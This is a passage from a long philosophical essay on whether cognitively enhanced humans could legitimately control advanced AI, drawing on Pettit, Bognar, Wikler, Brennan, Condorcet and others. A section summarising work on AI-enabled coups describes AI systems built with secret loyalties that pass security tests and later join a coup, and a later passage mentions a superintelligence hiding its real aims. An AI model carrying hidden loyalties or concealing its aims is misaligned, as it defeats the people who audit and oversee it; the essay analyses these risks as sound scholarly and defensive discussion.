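Someone can have power over you without dominating you if you set the terms. In Pettit's example, you are spending too much on weekend trips, so you give a friend your passport and ask them to return it only at a week's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, they are carrying out your wishes. The commissioned team would like to be in the friend's position, since the public gave it the job. But the public can't tell whether the team has switched on only safe systems as easily as you can tell whether a friend has returned your passport on time.

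The public's original vote for the team doesn't solve this problem. Pettit mentions that a foreigner might agree to become a slave to live in ancient Rome, and would be a slave from then on. Being free to leave would help more than having once agreed, but nobody can leave a world that superintelligence is changing.

Pettit's equal control is shared among the citizens of one state. Between states, he wants an order in which no people dominates another, though other writers in the same tradition lean more towards a worldwide citizenry. Applied to AI, Pettit's own position would require an equal say for citizens within each country and protection for each country from domination by the others. Globally, this is closer to the representative standard than to the equal-share standard, because a voter in Tuvalu and a voter in India need not have equal influence.

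Pettit agrees that freedom from domination is not the only thing that matters. If these 300 people were the only ones who could prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone, it might be reasonable to accept their rule, at least for a while. Their control would still not be control by humanity.

### A few people already have this power

A strong objection is that all of this is already true of the few people who run AI companies and governments. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks who will control the people who control AI, and argues that rule by an AI oligarchy may be little better than an AI catastrophe. Pettit concedes that existing constitutions rarely combine the institutions he recommends, and usually only half achieve them. If people are already dominated, it may not seem to matter whether those who dominate them have an IQ of 130 or 175.

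The objection is right that present arrangements fail Pettit's tests in many places, but they could fail by more and in ways that are harder to reverse. Enhancement might make things worse because the advantage can be inherited and can compound, and because other people can't follow the reasoning behind decisions and lose the leverage that their work and military service gave them.

Elites have always passed wealth to their children, but they pass on talent less reliably. Suppose half of the variation in IQ comes from genetic effects that pass directly from parents to children. If two parents naturally score 130, their children will average about 115, because luck and environment produced part of the parents' scores. If two otherwise average parents score 130 entirely because of enhanced genes, their children should average about 130. The group's advantage would fade only if each generation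 had children with people outside it, in which case the first generation of children would average 15 points above normal and the grandchildren 7 or 8.

Inherited enhancement is harder to take away than older privileges, because a government can tax an inherited fortune but not a genome. It is also easier to share, although sharing it takes a generation, because a government could offer the same genes to everyone else's children, which it couldn't do with a throne. Drugs and implants aren't inherited, but rich parents can buy them for their children.

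The advantage could compound if enhanced scientists improve the methods of enhancement. If the first generation gains 10 points and each generation increases the available gain by half, the fifth generation could gain about 50 points. But if the new methods worked on any embryo, a family that joined late could get the whole gain at once, so only people who kept declining enhancement, or whom the enhanced shut out, would fall further behind. Wealth also compounds, and AI companies use their systems to build better ones. Those systems improve within months, while a human generation takes decades, so today's elites may be the greater worry on this point.

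The comprehension gap is a bigger change. Today's rulers are no cleverer than their ablest critics. If a minister's plan for a power station contains a mistake, a retired engineer may spot it, and voters who can't follow the argument can hear from engineers in rival parties. If enhanced people held nearly all the top positions, most critics able to find the mistake would belong to the group that made it. They might still speak up, as doctors sometimes do about other doctors, but they would share the group's interests. Existing elites rely on secrecy to stop outsiders from judging their decisions, but an enhanced group might be just as hard to judge even if it published everything.

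The remaining difference is how much the minority depends on everyone else. Carvalho argues that the owners of capital, skilled people and ordinary workers have depended on each other throughout history, and that capable AI and robots could end this. Elites would then have less reason to pay for public education or a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. He also mentions the samurai, expert Japanese swordsmen who lost their position in society when conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them. Rifles made large numbers of ordinary people useful to the state, whereas robot soldiers would make them less useful.

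AI would cause this loss of leverage even if nobody had an enhanced mind, so the loss can't be an objection to enhancement alone. But enhancement would affect who kept some leverage. If nobody else could oversee advanced AI, the 300 members of the commissioned team could halt it by staying home for a week. A strike by 300 bus drivers would not halt it, and would have even less effect if the buses drove themselves.

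### Seizing power without enhancement

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group with ordinary minds could use AI to take over a country. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, which made the plot hard to keep secret. If each plotter has a 1 per cent chance of talking, a plot of 1,000 people has about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret, while a plot of ten has a 90 per cent chance.

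The authors identify three ways advanced AI could let a small group stage a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could have sole access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

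Plotters who succeeded would meet the weak standard as long as their systems kept obeying them, but would fail the representative standard completely. An enhanced group that had come to power lawfully would look much better, but the plotters' rule might be easier to undo. If loyal troops recaptured the data centres, the elected government would understand the systems about as well as the plotters had. Removing an enhanced group might leave nobody in effective control if only enhanced people could direct the systems.

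Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several parties access to the most capable systems, so that no group can use them alone. This helps less when only one group understands the systems. They also recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, which would be particularly useful for implants because an implant company could hide the same loyalty in all 3,000 owners' devices.

A coup also happens at a definite time, after which people know that somebody has broken the law and that they should resist. The voluntary class could come to run AI through thousands of lawful, deserved promotions, and people might never have a clear reason to object.

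### A split that nobody forced

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) asks what would be wrong with a division into two classes that nobody had forced on anyone. He assumes that genetic enhancement is safe, well regulated, clearly beneficial, and affordable for most people. He also assumes that everyone has equal access, nobody has to use it, and the state is a decent liberal democracy. He makes these assumptions because it would be too easy to explain an unequal future by supposing that only the rich could buy the technology.

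The division in Bognar's society arises because many people distrust the government, scientists and large companies. Some of them resist or avoid good evidence about enhancement, as many did with evidence about Covid vaccines. They may believe that nature is kind and technology dangerous, or that changing our genes would destroy human dignity. Better-educated people tend to be more trusting and to accept enhancement. Over time their descendants become cleverer, healthier and richer, while the descendants of those who refused fall into a large underclass. Everyone still has the same civil liberties and political rights.

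Bognar starts with distributive theories of justice, which concern how a society should share out benefits and opportunities. John Rawls's principles require equal basic liberties, which everyone in this society has. They also require economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off, and the inequalities here might do so, because enhanced people's inventions could make everybody richer. Bognar finds Rawls's remaining requirement, fair equality of opportunity, puzzling. Unenhanced people can't compete for the best jobs on equal terms. But the principle requires equal chances only for people of equal talent and effort, and the state has already offered everyone the means to become more talented.

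The state could compensate the people who refused, but it would then be paying them for a disadvantage they brought on themselves by ignoring evidence. It could declare them incompetent to decide, but that would soon lead to coercion.

According to luck egalitarianism, another distributive theory, an inequality is unjust if people are worse off through no fault or choice of their own. Someone who grows up among people who distrust vaccines may come to distrust enhancement, which looks like bad luck, but we normally expect adults to respond to evidence. Some luck egalitarians decide such cases by asking whether society could reasonably expect people to avoid the disadvantage. Bognar thinks liberals on both sides could agree that society should not expect anyone to use enhancement, because it is a personal decision. He concludes that the disadvantage results from choice and the state has no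 duty to remove it.

Bognar's test seems to support the opposite conclusion. As he describes it, a disadvantage counts as bad luck if society could not reasonably expect people to avoid it. If society can't reasonably expect people to enhance themselves, it can't reasonably expect them to avoid the disadvantages of remaining unenhanced, so it does owe them something. Bognar could reply that people should bear the consequences of their personal decisions, but that would be a different principle.

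Bognar's argument is also much weaker for children. He calls the disadvantages self-imposed, but a child whose parents distrusted geneticists has had bad luck by any ordinary standard. Luck egalitarians therefore have a stronger objection to the division than he allows, at least from the second generation on.

Relational theories of justice are concerned with whether people can deal with each other as equals. Pettit describes his own theory as relational. People who hold such theories can condemn a hierarchy even if it arose fairly and made everyone richer. Bognar replies that very unequal abilities need not produce a hierarchy, since the two groups might live side by side with equal rights and leave each other alone. His opponents would predict that the difference in ability would eventually turn into entrenched power and lead to domination.

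Bognar grants that prediction for the sake of argument, but argues that preventing the hierarchy would conflict with a liberal state's duty to be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Restricting enhancement would favour people who think it wrong to alter human genes over people who don't, while leaving everyone free to choose would let the hierarchy form. He considers calling the hierarchy a structural injustice, meaning one that arises from accepted practices without anyone behaving wrongly. To correct it, though, the state would still have to push people into enhancement, restrict other people's choices, or reward irrational refusals. He leaves the conflict between neutrality and equality unresolved.

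The state could prevent hierarchy by limiting what enhanced people can control, without interfering with enhancement. The stalemate depends on the assumption that interference is the only way. Many countries bar judges from hearing cases about their own relatives without taking a view on whether family life is good. A rule against any one group having sole control of advanced AI could likewise be neutral about enhancement. Supporters and opponents of enhancement would both have reason to accept the rule, because neither could be sure of being the group in control.

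### Would political rights survive?

The voluntary class resembles Bognar's enhanced population but is a harder case. It is only a tenth of humanity, whereas a large part of the population in his society accepts enhancement. The people who decline need not be irrational, because nobody has assumed that the treatments are unquestionably beneficial, and a parent might sensibly wait for thirty years of safety data. The voluntary class also comes to run AI, while Bognar's enhanced people mostly get better jobs and longer lives.

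If political rights kept their full force, the voluntary class would be in a weak position, because everyone else could outvote it by nine to one. Bognar notes that unenhanced people might come to dominate if ambitious politicians exploited their distrust of the elite, and might even oppress the enhanced. So much depends on whether voting could still change what happens.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how humanity could lose its influence over states and economies without anyone taking it away. They argue that states and economies serve people's interests partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. States and economies also depend on people's work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. States need workers, taxpayers, and soldiers who will obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues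 think this need helped to produce public education and wider political rights, and they cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education helped bring about democracy.

A tax strike could lose its force if AI companies replaced ordinary people as the main source of government revenue. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from ordinary people's work and spending, and a tenth of them refuse to pay, it loses 8 per cent of its income and will probably negotiate. If ordinary people provide only 5 per cent and AI companies the rest, the same refusal costs it half of 1 per cent. Governments that live mainly on oil money tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less, which is some evidence that governments funded by AI companies would do the same.

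A government that relies on human soldiers also risks a mutiny if it treats people very badly, because the soldiers come from the same families as the people they may have to shoot. Robot soldiers have no such family ties, and AI surveillance could help a government break up a protest before many people had joined.

All of this could happen without anyone plotting it. A ministry might use AI to draft regulations because AI is quicker, and legislators might then ask an AI system what the regulations mean. A country that insisted on doing everything without AI would fall behind its neighbours. People would keep voting, but their representatives would have less and less influence over what the state did. Redistribution could make people even more dependent. If AI does most of the work and the state supports everyone from the profits, citizens lose their economic leverage over the state, which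 gains leverage over them as their source of income.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that influence will pass to AI systems and to institutions that no human really steers. An enhanced class could partly prevent this if its members could follow what the systems were doing, because some of the influence would then pass to them instead. By the weak standard, that would be better for human control, although unenhanced people would lose their influence either way.

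The process might take a few decades and leave every voter's legal rights unchanged. At first, a parliament elected mostly by unenhanced voters appoints enhanced people to oversee AI because they are the best candidates. Later, it accepts their advice on budgets because every attempt to overrule them has gone badly. By the time it wants to dismiss them, nobody else can run the power stations, and a general strike would barely slow the economy.

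Votes might not lose their force so completely. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in many democracies are very careful not to offend them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Once people expect governments to obey election results, that expectation can survive the conditions that helped create it. But there has not yet been a democracy that needed hardly any of its voters. Retired people have children and grandchildren who work, and Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything except producing oil revenue.

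Bognar's assumption that political rights would survive is therefore plausible as a claim about the law, but it is much less certain that those rights would still give unenhanced people power. Norway's experience suggests that they should try to settle the terms of control early, while governments still need their taxes and their work. If they wait until the voluntary class runs AI, they may still outnumber it nine to one, but they would depend on its willingness to obey the majority.

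## If the enhanced judge better, may they decide for everyone?

Enhanced people might admit that nobody chose them to control AI but still claim the right to do so because they would make better decisions. They could defend paternalism, restricting people's liberty for their own good, on the grounds that ordinary adults can no longer look after themselves in a world of advanced AI. Or they could defend epistocracy, rule by the knowledgeable, arguing that ordinary voters' mistakes about AI endanger everyone.

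### How a competent adult could become incompetent

The philosopher Daniel Wikler developed the paternalist argument in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). He starts from a common practice. If an adult has a severe cognitive disability, a court may stop that person from signing contracts or managing an inheritance, and most people accept this because the person could otherwise come to serious harm. Wikler asks whether people of ordinary intelligence might one day be in the same position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

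1. Society may restrict the liberties of adults who fall below a competence threshold, the level of ability a person needs to run their own life.
2. That threshold depends on how demanding life is.
3. How demanding life is depends on how people have arranged their society, and they mostly arrange it to suit their own abilities.
4. Enhanced people could therefore make life more demanding.
5. Ordinary adults could then fall below the threshold, although their own minds had not changed.
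6. Enhanced people would then be justified in restricting ordinary adults' liberties, for the same reason that ordinary adults now restrict other people's.

In Wikler's example, someone with a mild intellectual disability might manage well on a farm but get into trouble in New York. Enhanced people could likewise make society too complex for everyone else to cope with. Suppose they replaced ordinary pensions with a system in which savers choose among thousands of linked contracts, and one bad choice can wipe out a lifetime's savings. A bookkeeper who had always handled her own money could no longer do so safely.

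Competence might instead be purely relative, so that people are incompetent if they are far enough behind everyone else. Ordinary adults would then become incompetent as soon as enough people overtook them, even if life got no harder. A fixed threshold protects them better. Wikler tentatively concludes that in some circumstances enhanced people might even have a duty to treat ordinary adults paternalistically.

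Wikler imagines a society where most people are enhanced, and a society usually has good reason to arrange itself for most of its members. Suppose a more complicated law of contract would earn each enhanced person £100 a year and cost each unenhanced person £50. In a town of 100 people, 90 of them enhanced, the enhanced would gain £9,000 in total and the unenhanced would lose £500. If only 10 were enhanced, the gain would be £1,000 and the loss £4,500. The same reasoning therefore favours rules that the unenhanced can understand when they are the majority.

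The voluntary class, with a tenth of the population, would therefore have a much weaker case for making life more demanding. It might still do so if its members ran the AI systems that handle pensions, loans and medical care, since they could then change how those things worked without needing a majority. A reliable AI adviser might let the bookkeeper cope with the new pensions as easily as she coped with the old ones, but she would then depend on whoever controlled the adviser.

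### The liberal reply

Michael Gentzel answers Wikler with what he calls the Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". He accepts that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but argues that it doesn't let enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability. A normal adult doesn't stop being competent because someone else has become cleverer. He suggests that classical liberalism could protect groups that enhancement would otherwise leave without rights.

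This reply defeats the purely relative view of competence. It works less well against a moving threshold, because Wikler can agree that only incompetent people lose their liberties and add that normal adults would have become incompetent. A liberal needs a further principle about who may move the threshold. One plausible principle is that people who make life harder for others can't use that difficulty to justify controlling them. For example, a neighbour who digs a pit across your path owes you a bridge and gains no right to tell you where to walk.

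The practice Wikler starts from is also changing. In 2006, Britain abolished its common-law bar on voting by people who lacked mental capacity, and the United Nations adopted a convention that requires states to help disabled people exercise their legal rights and take part in politics. Many lawyers now prefer to help people make their own decisions, and to appoint someone else to decide only as a last resort. If that is the right way to treat people with disabilities today, enhanced people should also start by offering to help others make their own decisions.

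Competence also depends on the decision. Roberts (2018) defends an account in which people earn a right to non-interference by showing certain capacities, such as the capacity to acquire knowledge, and riskier choices require greater capacities. A person might therefore be competent to refuse a vaccine but not a heart operation. Few decisions are riskier than switching on a superintelligence, so on this account perhaps hardly anyone is competent to make that decision. But a right to non-interference covers only a person's own life, and switching on a superintelligence puts other people at risk too. Enhanced people would need a right to decide for others, which they don't gain by being competent to run their own lives.

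In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) extends to politics the worry that people who can only play Go Fish will be left out when others play bridge. Democracies already exclude children from voting and have institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand, so beings far more capable than us might claim a similar right to exclude us. Douglas counts losing protection against such exclusion as a possible harm of enhancement, to be weighed against benefits such as faster scientific progress.

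The comparison with children is weak because nearly all children grow up and get the vote, while an unenhanced adult would have no prospect of getting it.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

John Stuart Mill wanted every adult to have a vote, with some exceptions such as people who could not read, but he did not want the votes to be equal. In an 1859 pamphlet, he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he added that educated people must never have enough votes to outvote everyone else, since they might then pass laws to suit themselves. Britain gave graduates an additional vote, for separate university seats in Parliament, until a 1948 law abolished this mild form of plural voting.

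Mill's limit would give unenhanced people less protection than it appears to. In a country of 100 voters, 10 of them enhanced, each enhanced voter could have eight votes. The enhanced would have 80 votes between them and the others 90, which is within Mill's limit. But if the enhanced all agreed, they could win any vote by persuading six of the other 90 voters.

The philosopher David Estlund is the best-known critic of the idea that superior knowledge is enough to give someone legitimate authority. He calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy" (summarised in Rost 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). A dentist may know that you should stop eating sweets, but that doesn't give her the right to make you stop. Estlund also points out that educated people may share biases that nobody has yet noticed, so a vote weighted towards them could produce worse decisions as well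 as being less fair. Enhanced people could easily have such biases. If they had all gone to the same few schools and worked for the same few companies, they might sincerely overrate the benefits of fast AI development.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan tries to avoid the boss objection by starting from people's right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, rather than from a right of knowledgeable people to rule. If a jury convicted a defendant without listening to the evidence, we would say it had wronged him, even if he was guilty. Voters also impose their decisions on people by force, and Brennan thinks many of them are as careless as that jury. He concludes that it may be just to limit the power of incompetent voters, for example by requiring voters to pass a test, giving informed people extra votes, or giving a council of experts a veto.

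Many defenders of democracy say that each person has a claim not to be ruled by others, whatever the results. Estlund compares this claim with the right against paternalism, which also rests on respect for a person's control over their own life but is limited by the person's competence. Anyone who relies on the claim therefore needs to explain whether incompetence limits it too. Mráz (2016) similarly argues that political equality gives conflicting guidance below a threshold of minimal competence.

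The answer depends on what voters have to be competent at. They mostly choose who will hold office and judge whether life has got better or worse under the incumbents, which they can do without understanding monetary policy. Brennan is right that voting still requires some knowledge and that many voters lack it. But enhancing other people would not worsen that lack unless the enhanced made politics harder to follow.

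Brennan's principle can also disqualify enhanced people. Suppose the commissioned team understands a superintelligence better than anyone else does, but still can't reliably predict what it will do. Its members would be the best people available and could still be incompetent, just as the best surgeon of 1700 was not competent to transplant a heart. If everyone has a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, neither the team nor anyone else may switch the system on.

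### If the enhanced were also better people

Rost notes that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought rule by guardians, a class of people with superior knowledge, would demand impossible levels of both knowledge and virtue. Enhancement might supply the knowledge, and some philosophers hope it could also supply the virtue. They propose using drugs, implants or genetic changes to make people more altruistic, fairer or less prone to rage.

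In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, Sparrow (2014) argues that successful moral bioenhancement would threaten political equality. If we could reliably identify some people as much more moral than others, they would seem to have a claim to extra political power, because they would be more likely to use it for the public good. Sparrow doesn't think they would have higher moral status, so everyone's interests could still count equally. He adds that the case for their rule would be strongest if they had been enhanced both morally and cognitively.

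Sparrow tests this claim against several theories of democracy. On an elite theory, ordinary citizens can't really govern, and elections are valuable because they let people throw out bad rulers. Restricting office to morally enhanced people would then be an improvement. If democracy is valuable because it tends to find the right answers, morally enhanced people might find them more often. If it is valuable for its public debate, they might be better at judging arguments and less biased by self-interest. They might not want power, but Plato's guardians didn't want it either, and they governed out of duty.

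On the elite theory, where Sparrow finds the case strongest, the public could still remove its rulers, but only enhanced people could stand for office. Democracies already restrict who may stand (an American president must be at least 35), so such a rule could preserve contestability. It would still be a large loss because, unlike an age limit, it could exclude unenhanced people for life.

Sparrow himself doubts that moral enhancement will work, and thinks that enhancement that only seemed to work could be more dangerous than enhancement that did. Astronomers who expected to see canals on Mars kept seeing them for years, and people who had spent a fortune on moral enhancement might be just as slow to notice that it hadn't worked. Their claim to be more virtuous would also be hard to disprove, because people disagree about what virtue is. Authoritarian rulers already like to claim that only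 they can be trusted with the national interest, and they could knowingly use a bogus test of moral superiority to support that claim.

### When a thousand ordinary people beat an expert

Rule by the knowledgeable would be less attractive if ordinary people made better decisions as a group than experts did. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how this could happen. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of n voters is right with probability p, independently of the others, and n is odd. The chance that the majority is right is:

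P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With three voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 57.5 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, because we would expect about 551 of them to be right, and the majority is wrong only if the actual number is more than three standard deviations lower.

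| Who decides | Each is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 95% | 95% |
| 1,001 voters | 55% | 99.93% |
| 1,001 voters | 50% | 50% |
| 1,001 voters | 45% | 0.07% |
| 7 experts | 95% | 99.98% |

The majority of a thousand people who are each slightly more accurate than a coin flip is therefore right more often than a very good expert, and about 270 of them would be enough to match the expert. But if each voter is slightly less accurate than a coin flip, the majority is almost always wrong, and adding voters makes it even more likely to be wrong.

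Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that supporters of expert rule can also use the theorem, by letting only experts vote. Seven experts who judge independently and are each right 95 per cent of the time would reach the right majority decision slightly more often than the thousand voters. The theorem therefore supports asking several people rather than one, but not necessarily asking everyone.

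Steingrüber and Baum add that its assumptions almost never hold in real life, although mathematicians have found weaker versions. Independence is the most fragile assumption. Suppose the 1,001 voters are still right 55 per cent of the time on average, but on one question in ten a false story spreads and each voter's accuracy falls to 45 per cent. The majority gets nearly all of those questions wrong, so it is right only about 90 per cent of the time overall, which is worse than the single expert. Adding a million voters would not help. Sparrow makes a similar complaint about real democracies, where most citizens get their information from a limited range of media.

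Shared errors can ruin a panel of experts in the same way. If the seven experts all trained under the same teacher, and the teacher was wrong about one question in twenty, their agreement on those questions would mean very little. Three thousand implant owners who used the same software might be hardly more reliable than one. Rost cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that groups whose members think in different ways can outperform individual experts. An enhanced group would therefore judge better if it included some unenhanced people, even if each of them was less accurate.

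Whether a decision about AI resembles the 55 per cent case or the 45 per cent case depends on the question. People who have had an AI system assess their claims for sick pay know a good deal about whether it treats claimants fairly, and the system's designers may not, so a large group of users could easily beat a few experts. But if the question is whether a new superintelligence is hiding its real aims, voters have no experience of such systems and will not find out in time whether they guessed correctly, and many may have got their views from the same advertisements or few chatbots. Nobody has measured how accurate they would be, and there is no strong reason to expect even 50 per cent.

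Experts have had no practice with superintelligence either. An enhanced researcher might be right about existing systems 95 per cent of the time but be much less reliable about the first system smarter than she is.

### Questions of fact and questions of aim

The jury theorem applies only if there is a correct answer to find. Steingrüber and Baum divide the problem of aligning AI into a technical part, how to make a system follow given constraints, and a normative part, what those constraints should be. They point out that people often argue for democracy on the ground that nobody knows the truth about values, or even whether there is one. Anyone who argues that way can't easily also use the jury theorem, because it assumes there is a truth to find.

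Suppose the commissioned team has built a system that would prevent 30 million deaths a year but has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. Ten more years of safety work would reduce that risk to 0.5 per cent. Assume that everybody accepts these figures. Waiting would allow 300 million preventable deaths. It would also lower the chance of killing all eight billion people by 1.5 percentage points, which would save 120 million lives on average. Someone who counts only expected deaths would switch the system on now.

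Many reasonable people would still refuse. Some would say that extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths because it also prevents every future generation. Others would object to imposing any such risk on people who hadn't agreed to it. A woman dying of cancer might want the system today, while her healthy daughter would rather wait. The team used its superior intelligence to produce the figures, but that intelligence doesn't determine whether the mother's or the daughter's preference should prevail.

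An enhanced philosopher might reply that people make mistakes about values too, and that a better mind would make fewer. That is probably true of some mistakes. Slave-owners relied on bad arguments, and a clearer thinker could have exposed them. Steingrüber and Baum describe mixed procedures that would use this ability, such as collecting the public's reasons and letting experts add important ones that people had missed. But they also explain that if nobody can show that a view about values is correct, the people who impose it can't justify doing so by claiming certainty. They need a political justification instead, and giving everyone affected a say might provide one.

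They do not claim that this settles the matter in democracy's favour. In their view, the most promising version of the argument is that expert-chosen constraints would illegitimately coerce the people who use an AI. This succeeds only if people can be coerced through an AI's constraints, the coercion is illegitimate, a democratic procedure could justify it, and an expert procedure could not avoid it. A user who could switch to a rival AI with different constraints might not be coerced by either. The argument is much stronger for a single superintelligence that affected everyone, because nobody could switch.

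Facts and aims are also harder to separate than the example suggests. Somebody had to decide that the 2 per cent should cover only extinction, and not a world in which people survive but have lost control. Somebody also chose to compare no delay with a ten-year delay, rather than a two-year one. If the team makes all these choices, it may settle the answer while appearing only to report the facts.

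### How competence tests have worked in practice

People have often used claims about competence to exclude others from power. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to be able to read a section of the state constitution, or to understand or reasonably interpret it when someone read it aloud. A local official, nearly always white, chose the section and judged the answer, so he could give a white applicant one easy sentence and a Black applicant a page of tax law.

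Louisiana adopted a literacy test for voters in 1898, with property ownership as an alternative. It exempted men who could vote before 1867 and their sons and grandsons. Hardly any Black men could vote before 1867. The number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900.

A fair test might have been possible in principle, and in 1959 the US Supreme Court upheld a literacy requirement on that basis. Ten years later, in a case about Gaston County, North Carolina, the Court recognised that even an honest examiner would have failed more Black adults. The county had helped cause the illiteracy it was testing for by sending Black children to inferior segregated schools for decades. Congress suspended such tests in much of the South in 1965 and later banned them nationwide.

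Colonial powers made similar claims about whole peoples. Mill, who spent most of his career at the East India Company, thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern peoples he called barbarians, as long as it aimed to improve them. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the rule of its more powerful members. Its Covenant described the inhabitants as not yet able to cope with "the strenuous conditions of the modern world", and called their welfare a sacred trust. This reasoning is very close to Wikler's argument, because the rulers' own societies had made the world more demanding, and the rulers cited those demands as a reason to stay in charge.

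The trustee usually decided when the trust should end. South Africa received South West Africa, now Namibia, as a mandate in 1920 and later extended apartheid to the territory. In 1971 the International Court of Justice ruled that South Africa's presence there was illegal, but it stayed for nearly two more decades. The United Nations General Assembly had already rejected this approach in 1960, when it declared that a lack of political or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

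A defender of enhanced rule can object that these claims of superiority were false, whereas enhanced people really would be more able. The objection has some force, because this history doesn't show that a real difference in ability could never matter, and we rightly make surgeons and pilots pass tests. But an examiner gains no power by failing a would-be pilot. In Mississippi and Namibia, the people who judged others incompetent gained power by doing so, and they also controlled the schools that might have made those others competent. Enhanced people who set a competence test for decisions about AI would be in the same position, especially if they also controlled access to enhancement.

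### What better judgment can support

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority favours experts more than Estlund's does. As Rost explains it, Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do what they already have reason to do. A hiker who wants to get home before dark has good reason to obey a mountain guide, even if she can't follow the guide's reasoning. But she must be able to judge the guide's record, for instance by asking whether previous hikers came back.

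Rost writes about superintelligent AI, but the same condition applies to enhanced people. The commissioned team could earn authority over whether a particular type of system is safe by making many correct predictions that other people could check. It could not earn authority over how much risk the public should bear this way, because correct predictions would not help answer that question. For a system that is dangerous the first time anyone switches it on, even the team's safety record would come from different, easier cases.

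A veto needs less justification than a power to act. If the team wrongly blocks a safe system, people lose its benefits for a while but can ask another team to review it, whereas wrongly approving a dangerous system may kill everyone. So there is a reasonable case for forbidding laboratories to switch on any system the team considers unsafe, and a much weaker one for letting them switch on any system it approves. A veto can still do great harm, since in the earlier example each year of unnecessary delay would lead to 30 million deaths.

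Better judgment is a good reason to hire members of the voluntary class as engineers, advisers and inspectors. Each would hold a post by appointment, on terms that could be changed, and the class as a whole would have no claim to the posts. Implant owners would have a weaker case even for being hired, because if an owner's good decisions come mostly from the AI in her implant, they are evidence of the AI's judgment, not hers.

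Rost also describes a fiduciary theory of the state, in which authority comes from a duty to act in people's interests, like a trustee's duty to a child. The people need not have chosen the trustee, but they must be able to end the arrangement. The League's mandates imposed the duty but didn't give the people under them that power. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will (2025)* gives a reason to fear that people might also lose the power to end enhanced rule. Legitimate authority depends on people's conditional permission, which may become unconditional in practice if nobody feels qualified to resist a judgment that everyone considers superior.

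That could happen to a parliament that had delegated only technical questions to an enhanced team. Someone would have to decide whether each hard question was technical. Parliament might leave that to the team too, because the team would often understand best what a question involved. The team could then decide any question it chose to call technical.

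## Would enhanced people want what other people want?

Enhanced people could judge better than anyone else and still use their power for their own benefit. Supporters of the commissioned team answer that its members would be human, so they would care about roughly the same things as other humans. If so, the public might not have to supervise them as closely as it would an AI.

But people with the same motives can want incompatible things. Kant quotes a promise credited to Francis I of France, that he wanted whatever Charles V wanted. Both wanted Milan, and they fought several wars over it. Enhanced parents might love their children as much as other parents do, and for that reason want the best land and computing hardware for them. So it also matters how people with ordinary human motives behave when nobody can stop them.

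### A team with human motives

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI explain why they support enhancement. They think people could solve AI alignment, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Alchemists had the same trouble with turning lead into gold, but they could try again after failing, while a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would catch themselves rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

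Many researchers would rather have AI systems do this work. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They think humans are safer because humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people alive have the same basic concern for others as everyone else, and modestly enhanced people would have nearly the same brains and emotions as other people.

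They admit that a team might still pursue interests of its own, and that this matters far more when its job is to create superintelligence. They call the fear of a power grab entirely reasonable, but expect the danger to be manageable under three conditions:

1. The team's members are visibly altruistic and charitable from the start.
2. Enhancement raises their intelligence only slowly.
3. They work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

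Companies would also have to stop developing frontier AI first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race. Yudkowsky and Soares consider enhancement the most promising of several options, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work.

The first two conditions suit adults better than embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will become a charitable person, and genetic enhancement happens all at once. If embryos were enhanced, someone would have to pick the team after they had grown up, and "slowly" would have to mean modest gains in one generation before larger ones in the next. That would add decades to a plan that is already likely to come too late.

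Picking the right people would also be hard. Suppose 10,000 enhanced adults apply for the 300 places, and 5 per cent of them would misuse power. The selectors accept 80 per cent of the trustworthy applicants and 20 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, then draw the team at random from those accepted. About four of the 300 would be untrustworthy. If untrustworthy applicants could fake charity well enough to pass as often as everyone else, there would be about 15. Enhancement might also make them better at faking it.

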